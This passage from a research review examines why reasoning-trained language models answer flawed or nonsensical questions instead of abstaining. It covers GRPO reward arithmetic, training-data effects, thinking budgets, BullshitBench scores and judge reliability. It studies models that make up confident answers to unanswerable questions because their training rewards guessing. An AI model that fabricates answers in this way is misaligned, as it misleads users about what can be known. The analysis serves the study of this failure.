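Shi and colleagues report that this kind of training can reduce refusal rates by more than 80%. The fall from 30% to 8% is a reduction of 73%, so the higher figure must come from another model or test set. Shi and colleagues also report that average refusal rates were between 0 and 20% at the start of training, so reinforcement learning mostly removed a tendency to refuse that was already weak.

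Requiring one exact phrase also makes the loss harder to interpret. A response that explains that a number is missing but then puts a formula in the answer box would count as a failure. Training rewarded models for putting a mathematical answer in the box, so part of the change could be only in what they write there. The Llama results are also inconsistent. The description of the training curves gives an average of 20% to 25% for Llama without unanswerable training questions, but its final rates in the table are 1% or lower.

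Even so, this experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than any of the paired comparisons. The researchers didn't train the models to imitate reasoning traces, and they changed nothing except the reinforcement learning between the two tests.

### Why the reward favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, a model does better by guessing. The arithmetic is easy to follow in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each response,

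A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how much the model can change at each step.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a hard but answerable problem. Two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

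correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer or abstention: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The seven attempts at an answer have an average advantage of about +0.08, because two of them succeeded, while the abstention has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the model attempt such problems more often, even though most of the attempts failed. If all eight responses receive no reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. So on answerable questions, abstaining never has a higher advantage than the average attempt.

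Now suppose the question is unanswerable, only abstention is rewarded, and one response in eight abstains. Then μ = 0.125 and σ = 0.331, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each made-up answer gets −0.38. A single abstention is enough to push the model strongly toward abstaining. But if no response abstains, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that abstains 1% of the time will produce at least one abstention in a group of eight only about 8% of the time.

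By the same arithmetic, training could also reinforce guessing a missing premise. Large problem collections probably contain some accidentally flawed questions. If the question about James omitted the 60 metres but the answer key still listed 540, a response that guessed 60 metres would earn the reward. If it was the only one of the eight responses to earn it, its advantage would be +2.65. None of the studies here measures how common such questions are in training data.

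Shi and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which replaces the group average with a learned estimate of the expected reward. This doesn't change the basic incentive.

A penalty for wrong answers does change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs λ, abstention earns 0 and the model answers correctly with probability p, then an attempt earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average. Answering pays as long as λ is less than p / (1 − p). Ordinary training has λ = 0, so answering pays whenever there is any chance of being right.

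*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this prediction with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. On a sample of grade-school training problems, all answerable, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. With penalties below the threshold, it kept answering. With a penalty four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty a quarter above the threshold didn't stop it from answering, because its accuracy improved within 40 training steps and answering became worthwhile again.

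So the incentive has roughly the predicted effect on how often a model abstains. But the model that abstained on nearly everything hadn't learned to tell good questions from bad ones.

The calculation is also incomplete, because it explains only why a model stops abstaining on sound questions, where an attempt might succeed. No answer to a question with a missing premise can be correct, and ordinary training includes few or no such questions. A model could in principle learn to attempt every sound question and still object to unsound ones. The experiment by Shi and colleagues is important because it shows that the habit of attempting an answer carried over to unsound questions.

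### Fifty responses from R1

Both s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B began abstaining less often without reinforcement learning of their own, so a model must be able to learn this behaviour from examples. Fan and colleagues tested whether a few examples would be enough by finetuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 responses that R1 had written to formulas with undefined variables.

They then tested the model on grade-school word problems. Its responses became much longer on both sound and flawed questions. It also began to write more on flawed questions than on sound ones, and it abstained less often. The training examples were all formulas, so the behaviour had carried over to a different kind of question.

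This shows how easily the behaviour can spread, but the training examples were unusual. In the main experiment, R1 abstained on only three of the 50 formulas (6%). If the training responses were similar, about 47 of the 50 demonstrated the failure under study, a long trace about an unanswerable question followed by an answer. A developer distilling a reasoning model would normally use answerable questions.

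Two further runs would show what the model had learned. Training on 50 of R1's responses to well-posed questions would test whether R1's reasoning style alone lowers abstention. Training on 50 short answers to the undefined formulas would test whether abstention falls even without long reasoning. For now, s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B are better evidence that ordinary distillation lowers abstention, because their developers were trying to teach reasoning, not this failure.

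### Which explanation fits best?

The best-supported explanation is that the training questions all have answers. Shi and colleagues tested this directly by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusals on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, compared with 8% after training on answerable problems alone. Both runs started from the same model and used the same algorithm.

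The lack of unanswerable questions in training and the lack of a reward for abstaining are two parts of the same explanation and can't be separated. If training included unanswerable questions but didn't reward abstaining, every response to them would receive a reward of 0, and these questions would provide no training signal under GRPO.

Fan and colleagues instead suggest that reinforcement learning puts too little pressure on models to be brief, and that other models then learn to be wordy through distillation. Their experiment with 50 responses supports the part about distillation but doesn't test the part about reinforcement learning.

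*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment that helps separate response length from abstention. The researchers used GRPO to train small reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. One version of the reward depended only on whether the model answered or abstained correctly. Another also subtracted a penalty for long responses. The abstention rates below cover the 4-billion-parameter models on the AbstentionBench questions that were neither subjective nor based on a false premise. The token counts also include an 8-billion-parameter model.

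| Training | Abstention rate | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Reward for correctness | 85% | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Reward for correctness, with length penalty | 84% | 243 | 275 |

The reward for correctness alone raised abstention by 16 points but shortened responses to unanswerable questions by only 7%. The length penalty shortened them by 81%. It didn't raise abstention any further on average, but its effect varied by model. On grade-school problems with a missing value, Qwen3-4B abstained more often with the length penalty than without it (87% against 73%), while Nemotron-3-Nano abstained less often (66% against 72%).

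The long responses and the failure to abstain may therefore have different causes. A lack of pressure to be brief could well explain why reasoning models write so much, but these models learned to abstain without becoming much briefer, and they still wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The o1 results are also consistent with separate causes, since o1 wrote more than twice as much when a premise was missing but abstained more often than GPT-4o.

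The experiment doesn't completely rule out the length explanation, because both versions included unanswerable questions in training. Testing whether brevity alone can preserve abstention would require training with a length penalty on only answerable questions. Brevity alone seems unlikely to preserve it, since a short guess satisfies the penalty as well as a short objection does.

Supervised finetuning can cause the failure, as it did in s1.1 and the smaller Tülu model. Reinforcement learning can too, as the experiment by Shi and colleagues showed. But neither method always lowers abstention. Supervised finetuning raised the larger Tülu model's overall abstention rate by 8 points. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise abstention in a model with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying what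 was missing. The behavior that the examples and rewards encourage seems to matter more than the training method.

The last candidate is deference. People may prefer responses that give them what they asked for, so a model trained on their preferences might learn not to question a request. Shi and colleagues mention preference data as a possible cause, but their training used a rule-based reward instead, so preference data can't explain the drop they measured. Instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training too, and they generally abstain more often than reasoning models.

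Tülu's preference stage raised abstention by 10 points at both model sizes, the opposite of what we would expect if it made the models more deferential. However, that average covers all six categories, and the improvement did not extend to missing premises. Preference data might therefore still explain why an instruction-tuned model such as GPT-4o answers half of the questions in MiP-GSM8K. A proper test would compare models trained on preference data that favours objecting to flawed questions with models trained on data that favours compliance.

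One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would train the same starting model in eight separate runs, independently varying whether the training includes unanswerable questions, whether it favours short responses, and whether the model learns by imitation or by reinforcement. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on A100 graphics processors to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so all eight runs would take at most about 1,200 hours if the imitation runs took no longer. Running the experiment on Tülu's public checkpoints from both before and after preference training would double the time, but would also show whether preference training changes the result.

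## Does thinking longer help or hurt the detection of bad premises?

Thinking longer can help a model find a flaw that appears only partway through solving the problem. When the flaw is visible from the start, more thinking mostly doesn't help and sometimes hurts. The evidence is thinner than for the effects of training, because few researchers have tested one model at several thinking lengths on the same flawed questions. Most who did chose flaws that were visible from the start.

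The previous section compared s1.1 with the instruction-tuned model it came from to show what the training did. This section keeps the weights the same and changes only the amount of thinking. Training for reasoning could lower a model's abstention rate overall, and the trained model could still abstain more often when it thinks for longer. The distinction also matters to users, who can't retrain a model but can often choose how much it thinks.

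### Long traces and hard questions

Models often write very long traces when they fail on ill-posed questions, but this doesn't show that the length causes the failure, because a hard question can cause both. Suppose a test has 50 questions with an obvious gap in the premises and 50 with a subtle one. A model writes 300 tokens on each obvious question and abstains on 45 of them. It writes 3,000 tokens on each subtle question and abstains on 5. The failure rate is then 90% for the long responses and 10% for the short ones. Yet stopping the model at 300 tokens on the subtle questions might not produce any more abstentions, because it may not have found the gap by then.

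Failing to notice a missing premise can also make a trace longer. A model that concludes after 300 tokens that James's sprint distance is missing can say so and stop, while one that doesn't will keep trying possible distances. The failed traces would then be longer even if the extra text did no harm.

Researchers can avoid both problems by giving one model the same questions several times and changing only how much it thinks. They have done this by cutting the reasoning trace short, changing an effort setting, or turning thinking off.

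### A token budget for s1.1

Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning traces after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and then made the model give a final answer. They tested it on four AbstentionBench test sets: GSM8K-Abstain, UMWP, and two multiple-choice sets, one on graduate-level science and one on school and college mathematics.

As its thinking budget grew, s1.1 answered more of the sound questions correctly. Its abstention rate on flawed questions stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on UMWP. The trend was similar whether s1.1 always chose the most likely next token or sampled with some randomness.

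R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same pattern on the two multiple-choice sets, where a larger budget generally raised accuracy and reduced abstention. The budget made less difference on GSM8K-Abstain and UMWP because the model often stopped on its own before 512 tokens.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward used in training biases models toward definite, confident answers. That could explain why a model tends to answer, but not why it answers more often when allowed to reason for longer. s1.1 was also trained without reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it could only have picked up such a bias from the solutions it was trained to imitate.

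A simpler possibility is that a longer trace contains more guesses to choose from. In the ladder problem described earlier, s1.1's trace mentioned the missing length within the first few paragraphs. If the trace had ended there, it would have contained an objection and hardly any candidate answers. Answer options probably make this worse by supplying ready-made candidates, but abstention also fell on UMWP, which has no options.

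None of the four sets is a good test of flaws that a model must work through the problem to find. Three keep only the final question of each problem, so a reader can usually see at once that information is missing. The fourth, UMWP, is more varied but consists of elementary word problems. The sweep therefore shows the effect of extra thinking after a model has had ample chance to spot the flaw.

### What cutting a trace short changes

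Cutting a reasoning trace short can make the model's reply ambiguous. On average, s1.1 first voiced doubt about a MiP-GSM8K question before its second step, and its steps averaged about 63 tokens. By 512 tokens, it would usually have voiced a doubt but might not have worked out an answer. If it then replied that it couldn't determine the total, it might only have meant that it hadn't finished.

A model that abstains for lack of time should also abstain on sound questions, so testing it on those would help show whether it had detected a bad premise or just run out of time. Kirichenko and colleagues plot accuracy and abstention rates at each token budget, but not how often s1.1 wrongly abstained on sound questions. Such abstentions could account for some of the lower accuracy at 512 tokens.

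The published results don't rule out that a model may answer more often when it thinks longer and also get better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model abstains on 60% of flawed questions and 20% of sound ones at 512 tokens, and on 45% and 2% at 4,096. Its abstention rate on flawed questions falls by 15 points, but if the test has equal numbers of each kind, the share of its abstentions that are justified rises from 75% to 96%.

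The words "Final Answer" at each cut also prompt the model to answer. Since they appear at every budget, they can't explain the trend on their own, but they may lower the abstention rate throughout.

Even 4,096 tokens, the top of the sweep, may be too few. s1.1 averaged 5,024 tokens on MiP-GSM8K when it could finish, and its ladder trace stopped at the limit without a conclusion. We can't tell from the sweep whether s1.1 would have returned to its objection with more tokens.

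Researchers can also lengthen a trace by preventing the model from ending it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) recounts that s1's developers used this method to raise its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. More reasoning may therefore help even when a model seems to have finished. On a flawed question, it might lead the model to reject a guess or to abandon a correct objection. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test this.

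Cutting the trace short doesn't always work, either. R1-Distill-Llama-70B sometimes continued reasoning in its response after the marker that ends the trace. The researchers added a phrase that made it stop more reliably, but without that phrase the length of its reasoning differed considerably from the set budget.

Liu and colleagues avoided one of these problems by interrupting the same failed trace at many points. On more than half of the questions with unfinished traces, the model would have done better if it had been stopped earlier, at the right point, but a fixed thinking budget can't identify that point.

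### Effort settings

For OpenAI's o1, from 2024, Kirichenko and colleagues could change only the effort setting. The table shows its abstention rates on flawed questions.

| Effort | Graduate-level science | GSM8K-Abstain | School and college mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium (default) | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

The paper concludes that the default setting gives the best abstention, but this holds only for the science questions. On the other two sets, low effort scored one point higher. On GSM8K-Abstain, o1 already abstained on almost everything, so more thinking could help little, and it did no visible harm.

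On the science questions, abstention rises by 15 points and then falls by 18 as thinking gets longer. These estimates are rough because the underlying collection has only 198 questions, and the researchers kept only those with some context to delete. A swing that large is still probably more than chance. Abstention would not peak in the middle if more thinking always helped or always hurt.

### Nonsense questions

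The largest comparison of thinking settings comes from BullshitBench, a 2026 benchmark by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity gives the example of asking how an invoice's font weight affects a company's earnings.

The font question presupposes a connection that doesn't exist, so it is closest to the false-premise questions in AbstentionBench. Such questions are not quite ill-posed in the sense used so far, because no fact about the company would make the font question answerable and its premises don't contradict each other. The failure is similar, though, since the model answers a question it should have challenged.

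Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every response. A response scores 2 for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for pointing out a problem but still going along with the premise, and 0 for treating the nonsense as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

Gostev's undated write-up for Arena, a company that ranks AI models, covers models up to about March 2026. Each percentage is the share of questions whose premise a model clearly rejected.

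| Developer | Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% |

The exact ranking is uncertain. Gostev writes that Claude models hold the top eleven places, the lowest scoring 74%, but Qwen's score of 78% would put it in that group.

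By 7 May 2026, when Gostev (petergpt on GitHub) added the chat version of GPT-5.5, the *BullshitBench v2* leaderboard had grown to 156 combinations of model and thinking setting. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 premises, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly rejected only 8 in the older set of 55 general questions, so the rates depend a good deal on the choice of questions.

Gostev reports that extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic's. He says training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever it is given, so it uses a larger reasoning budget to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question should be answered. But his chart of the effect includes only the models that got worse, so we can't use it to judge how common the effect is.

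A fuller count appears in an independent critique, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, which reanalysed 8,000 of the published responses. It found 25 models with results at different reasoning levels. More reasoning raised the score of 8, lowered the score of 11 and made no significant difference to 6. The models that improved were mostly from Anthropic, Alibaba's Qwen family and xAI's Grok family. Those that got worse were mostly from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The average changes, on the scale from 0 to 2, were

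- +0.043 for Anthropic
- −0.088 for OpenAI
- −0.098 for Google
- −0.273 for Moonshot.

Apart from Moonshot's, these changes are at most 5% of the scale. The critique gives an average of +0.043 for the 7 Claude models and −0.037 for the other 18, which works out to about −0.015 for all 25. So Gostev's claim holds for OpenAI, Google and Moonshot but not for Qwen and Grok, and the average effect across all the models is close to zero.

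AI Productivity reports that on 100 questions, GPT-5.4 clearly rejected 48% of the premises with reasoning off and 42% at the maximum setting. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points, larger than the difference itself. Using the same questions in both runs reduces the error somewhat, but a six-question difference in one model is still weak evidence of an effect.

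The differences between models are far larger, even within one company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the premises, while its later Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91%. How a developer trains a model seems to matter much more than whether the user turns thinking on.

### Does the score measure detection?

The critique's main objection is that BullshitBench does not separate noticing the nonsense from refusing to go along with it. In one response, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the response 0. A response like this would probably have counted as a success under PCBench's more lenient standard.

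Ashita Orbis argues that reasoning leads models to notice more nonsense but also to engage with it more fully, so their scores can fall even as their detection improves. Orbis also argues that the scoring rules penalise long responses. With more reasoning, responses became 47 characters shorter on average for the Claude models and 155 characters longer for other models. Models whose responses grew tended to lose points.

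The evidence for a length penalty is weak. Responses from models unrelated to Claude average about 3,900 characters, so an extra 155 characters is an increase of about 4%, or roughly one sentence. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation. Even that 14% may not reflect a penalty for length, because a model that accepts a nonsensical premise has more to write about than one that rejects it.

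The critique's main example gives its argument little support. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected the premise of a legal question outright and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", drew on several theories to answer it, and scored 0. The critique presents the second response as evidence of deeper understanding, but nothing in the quoted part shows that the model had noticed a problem, and the response would have led the user to believe that the question made sense.

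The critique reports that about 6% of failed responses contained phrases such as "not a real concept", which it used to estimate how many showed some recognition of the nonsense. This estimate may be too low, because the same search found such phrases in only 33% of the responses that clearly rejected the premise. If the search missed recognition equally often in the failed responses, the true share would be about 18%. Human readers would have to settle the figure, and they would need to read the responses with reasoning on and off separately to show whether reasoning changes detection or only style.

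Moving the 6% up to a score of 1 barely changes the standings. Anthropic's average rises from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. The drop with reasoning doesn't depend on a single judge, since all three gave the affected models lower scores by similar amounts (0.13 to 0.17 on average).

The critique is a modest analysis that took an afternoon with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to its companion post, Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*. Its objection is sound by definition, because the score measures what the user is told, but its claim that reasoning improves hidden detection remains unproven. What the user is told is arguably the right thing to measure when someone asks a nonsensical medical question.

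### Switching thinking off in one model

Hybrid models allow a more direct comparison because they can answer with or without a reasoning trace. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used four of them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 32B. It measured how much flawed sources influenced each model. Because the flaws were in the evidence, not the question, the study applies to ill-posed questions only by analogy.

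A source with a specious methodology had almost no influence on the models even with thinking off, and the same was true with thinking on. Thinking didn't help them discount a source with impossible statistics. In both modes, that source influenced every model almost exactly as much as one with valid statistics, with a difference of no more than 0.03 on the study's scale.

The result for impossible statistics is more interesting because a reasoning model ought to be good at checking numbers. The models presumably could have checked them but didn't. In three of the four models, thinking even made a plausible presentation slightly more persuasive relative to a minimal one.

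By contrast, all three Qwen3 models tested on PCBench named more of the flaws with thinking on. But this advantage disappeared when the prompt told them to check the premises. With thinking off, that instruction raised the share of flaws they named by 37 to 45 percentage points, several times as much as thinking alone did. So thinking seems to have helped these models mainly by making them more likely to look for a flaw, and a sentence in the prompt did that better with far fewer tokens.

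However, turning thinking off doesn't remove all reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens on competition mathematics with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. On 500 mathematics problems, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 tokens that signal reflection in Qwen3-8B's direct answers and none in those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of similar size.

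The comparison between modes therefore contrasts more reasoning with less, and it may understate the effect of reasoning. The modes can also differ in style, because developers train hybrid models on separate examples for each. A model might object less often in one mode because its training examples for that mode contained fewer objections.

### Flaws that take working to find

The best argument for longer thinking is that some flaws can't be found without it. Suppose James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. His sister runs twice as far as he does each week, and she runs 900 metres a week. No two of these statements contradict each other. To find the conflict, a solver has to work out that James runs 540 metres, double it to get 1,080, and compare that with 900, so a model that answers after one line of arithmetic can't find it.

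A model needs extra steps to detect the bad premise here, but they may not be enough. Asked how far James runs, it can calculate 540 metres and then generate another thousand tokens checking the multiplication, without using the sentences about his sister.

Gu and colleagues' calculation from an earlier section helps to separate the two effects of length. If a model abstains only when it has detected the flaw, then at a budget of T tokens

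A(T) = D(T) × R(T),

where A is the abstention rate, D is the share of flawed questions on which the trace has detected the flaw by then, and R is the share of those on which the final response reports it. Letting the same trace run on can raise D but can't lower it, because the earlier text is still there. R can fall, because the model has more time to find a guess it likes.

In a hypothetical example, R falls from 70% at 512 tokens to 50% at 4,096. If the flaw is obvious, D might rise only from 95% to 98%, and the abstention rate would fall from about 67% to 49%. If the flaw is hard to find, D might rise from 10% to 60%, and the abstention rate would rise from 7% to 30%. Longer thinking would then seem to make the same model worse on a test with obvious flaws and better on a test with hard-to-find ones, even though R fell by the same amount on both.

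This fits both the s1.1 results, where the flaws were mostly obvious, and the generally better results of reasoning models on contradictions. But the contradiction tests mostly compare different models, so they can't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of different training. Varying the thinking budget on problems like those in MiP-MATH, where a solver has to set up the equations to find the gap, would be a much better test. Neither of the budget sweeps described here used such problems.

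Comparisons between model sizes provide a little indirect support. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no benefit from size among Llama 3.1 instruction-tuned models, which abstained 66%, 64% and 68% of the time at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more often on unanswerable mathematics. Perhaps greater ability helps mainly when a model has room to work through the problem, but this is only a suggestion because the two studies used different questions and prompts.

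Song, Shi and Zhao make a stronger claim for longer thinking in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They argue that models trained on a mixture with 10% unanswerable problems can use extra computation to reason about their own uncertainty. However, the large rise in refusals they report came from changing the training data. To show that the extra computation was responsible, they would need to test the trained model at several computation budgets and find that it told sound questions from unsound ones better with larger budgets.

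Suitably trained models may not need to think for long to detect bad premises. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a length penalty made responses far shorter with almost no loss of abstention on average. Most of the mathematics in that study was at grade-school level, so the result may not extend to flaws that take hundreds of tokens to uncover.

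### When each answer holds

Longer thinking should help when the flaw only becomes apparent while working through the problem, a smaller budget would run out before that point, and the model uses the extra steps to compare the premises. Instructing the model to check the premises makes it more likely to use the steps this way. If it only uses them to make more attempts at an answer, it may miss a contradiction however long it writes.

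Thinking longer is more likely to hurt when the model could see the flaw right away and its training has taught it to finish with an answer. The model then uses the extra text to guess, and answer options or familiar textbook values make those guesses look better. s1.1 and the ladder problem meet all of these conditions. The OpenAI, Google and Moonshot results on BullshitBench may be milder cases of the same problem, since a model can't discover by calculating that font weight is unrelated to earnings.

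Thinking makes little difference when a model already reports nearly every flaw, as o1 did on GSM8K-Abstain, or when it doesn't check for the flaw with or without thinking, as with the impossible statistics. So if a user suspects a question is flawed, asking the model to check the premises is a better first step than raising the thinking budget. Doing both makes sense if finding the flaw would take several lines of algebra.

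## How far can the scores be trusted, and how do people do on the same questions?

The scores can show large differences between models given the same test, but they are of little use for comparing results across studies. In the one study that compared reasoning models with people, the models recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than adults who knew that some questions might be flawed. But the adults also did worse on unanswerable questions than on sound ones, and schoolchildren who aren't warned often do much worse.

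### Precision and recall

Recall is another name for the abstention rate, and precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on ill-posed questions. A model that abstains on every question is useless, but on a test with 100 ill-posed questions and 100 sound ones, it would have a recall of 100/100 = 100% and a precision of 100/200 = 50%.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

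The table compares the model that always abstains with two more useful hypothetical models.

| Model | Abstentions, 100 ill-posed | Abstentions, 100 sound | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Fairly cautious | 60 | 5 | 60% | 92% | 73% |
| Less cautious | 48 | 2 | 48% | 96% | 64% |

F1 can also be misleading. The third model answers almost all the sound questions and catches nearly half of the flawed ones, but it has a lower F1 than the model that never answers.

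Kirichenko and colleagues mostly report recall because precision was close to 100% for most models on most of their datasets. Ranking the models by F1 gave much the same order. Recall alone is a reasonable summary of these results, but it would be a poor one for a model trained to abstain more often.

Precision also depends on how common flawed questions are. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, o1 abstained on 55.7% of the MiP-GSM8K questions and 0.3% of the sound originals. With equal numbers of each, more than 99% of its abstentions would be justified. If only one question in 100 were flawed, the figure would fall to about 65%, even with no change in the model's behaviour. The abstention rates on flawed and sound questions are therefore more informative than precision.

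### Differences between protocols

The main studies set up their tests differently.

| Study | Does the prompt warn of flaws? | Token cap | Unfinished traces | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | No | None stated | Not described | GPT-4o |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Not in the main test | 4,000 for the trace, 4,000 for the response | Cut off, and the model must answer | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
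| Liu and colleagues | Yes, and it offers "I don't know" | 10,000 | A separate kind of failure | Qwen3-32B, for the explanations |
| *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* | Yes, and it says to stop and abstain | 10,000 | Not described | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |

The warning probably matters most, because o4-mini named many more flaws on PCBench when told to check the premises. The last two studies in the table therefore measure how models respond after a warning. Their abstention rates should be higher than the same models would show with an ordinary user, who doesn't expect the question to be flawed.

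How unfinished traces are scored can matter almost as much. On the competition problems in SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable questions, made up an answer to 27.8%, and ran out of tokens on 55.3%. Liu and colleagues count the unfinished traces as failures, which gives an abstention rate of 17%. Leaving them out would give 16.9 / (16.9 + 27.8) = 38%. Someone who cared only about made-up answers could count the unfinished traces as successes and report 72%.

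How unfinished traces are counted also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate was 37 percentage points higher than R1-Distill-Llama-8B's under the published rule. If unfinished traces counted as successes, the gap would be only 10 points, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B left many more traces unfinished.

Kirichenko and colleagues avoid the problem by forcing an answer, but the forced answer may differ from the one the model would have reached by itself. Scores can also depend on how the model chooses each token. They found that s1.1 was considerably more accurate on reasoning questions when it always took the most likely next token than when it sampled.

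### Differences between judges

For most of these scores, another language model decides whether a response counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues checked three possible judges against human labels. They labelled 300 responses, used half to develop the judge and half to test it, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real abstentions it caught | Share of its "abstention" verdicts that were right |
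|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | 96% |

The researchers chose the smallest judge because it was cheap and about as accurate as the others. The 88% figure comes from 150 test responses, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

The three judges made different kinds of mistake. The published figures imply that the small Llama judge labelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions, and GPT-4o about 2%. If one model really abstained 70% of the time and another 40%, the small judge would report about 61% and 39%, and GPT-4o about 55% and 32%. Both judges would understate both rates and shrink the 30-point gap between the models to 22 or 23 points.

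If a judge makes the same mistakes with every model, it should understate the differences between them. Such errors are therefore unlikely to have created the drops of 20 and 28 points that Kirichenko and colleagues found after training for reasoning. But the judge's mistakes might differ between models, and none of the labelled responses came from a reasoning model or from the mathematics and science sets. R1-Distill-Llama-70B sometimes kept reasoning in its final response, where the judge could mistake a passing doubt for an abstention, which would make the drop look smaller than it was.

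The judge's prompt also included a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label might be wrong. The label may still bias the judge towards the expected verdict in unclear cases. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* adapted the same prompt, including the label.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each response from its last two paragraphs alone. This saves money and usually captures the conclusion, but a model might point out the missing fact in its first paragraph and then work through an example. The judge would see only the example and would probably record a definite answer. Replies that end by offering to help once the user supplies the missing number, like GPT-4o's reply about Kyle's book, do better under this rule.

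Fan and colleagues found GPT-4o's verdicts "not very stable" when it looked for doubts within traces, which is why they repeated those checks.

### The same model on different questions

The choice of questions can change a model's score more than any of these settings. In a single experiment with the same judge, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% of the swapped questions in MiP-SVAMP, 17% of MiP-GSM8K, 6% of the formulas and 4% of MiP-MATH. Qwen3-8B abstained on 80% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP but 47% of those in SUM.

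Even two question sets made from the same source can give very different results. o1 abstained on 56% of MiP-GSM8K and 95% of GSM8K-Abstain. The studies used different judges, but most of the gap is probably because GSM8K-Abstain deletes much more of each question.

The ranking of models also changes between question sets. Among the five instruction-tuned models that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 had the highest abstention rate on MiP-SVAMP and MiP-GSM8K and the lowest on the other two sets. A claim that one model abstains more than another is therefore incomplete without the questions used. AbstentionBench averages over 20 datasets, so its overall score depends less on any one of them, but that average combines near-perfect scores on questions with no known answer and near-zero scores on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

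### Questions that are still solvable

Some questions can be answered even after a sentence is deleted, because the sentence was redundant or the reader can infer what it said. A model that answers such a question correctly is still scored as failing to abstain.

Fan and colleagues had people check whether their questions were really unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a modified version of Natural Questions, a dataset of real search-engine queries, after finding that many of its supposedly unanswerable queries made sense without the missing passage. They used an automatic rule to make their own three mathematics and science sets. Two of those sets are multiple-choice, so some questions may still have one option that is clearly the best.

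If 10% of the questions labelled unanswerable can in fact be solved, a perfect model scores 90%, and one that abstains on 60% of the truly flawed questions scores 54%. Labelling errors on this scale matter when comparing good models, but they can't explain the very low scores. Bad labels alone would explain R1's 17% on MiP-GSM8K only if about five in six of the questions were still solvable after people had checked them.

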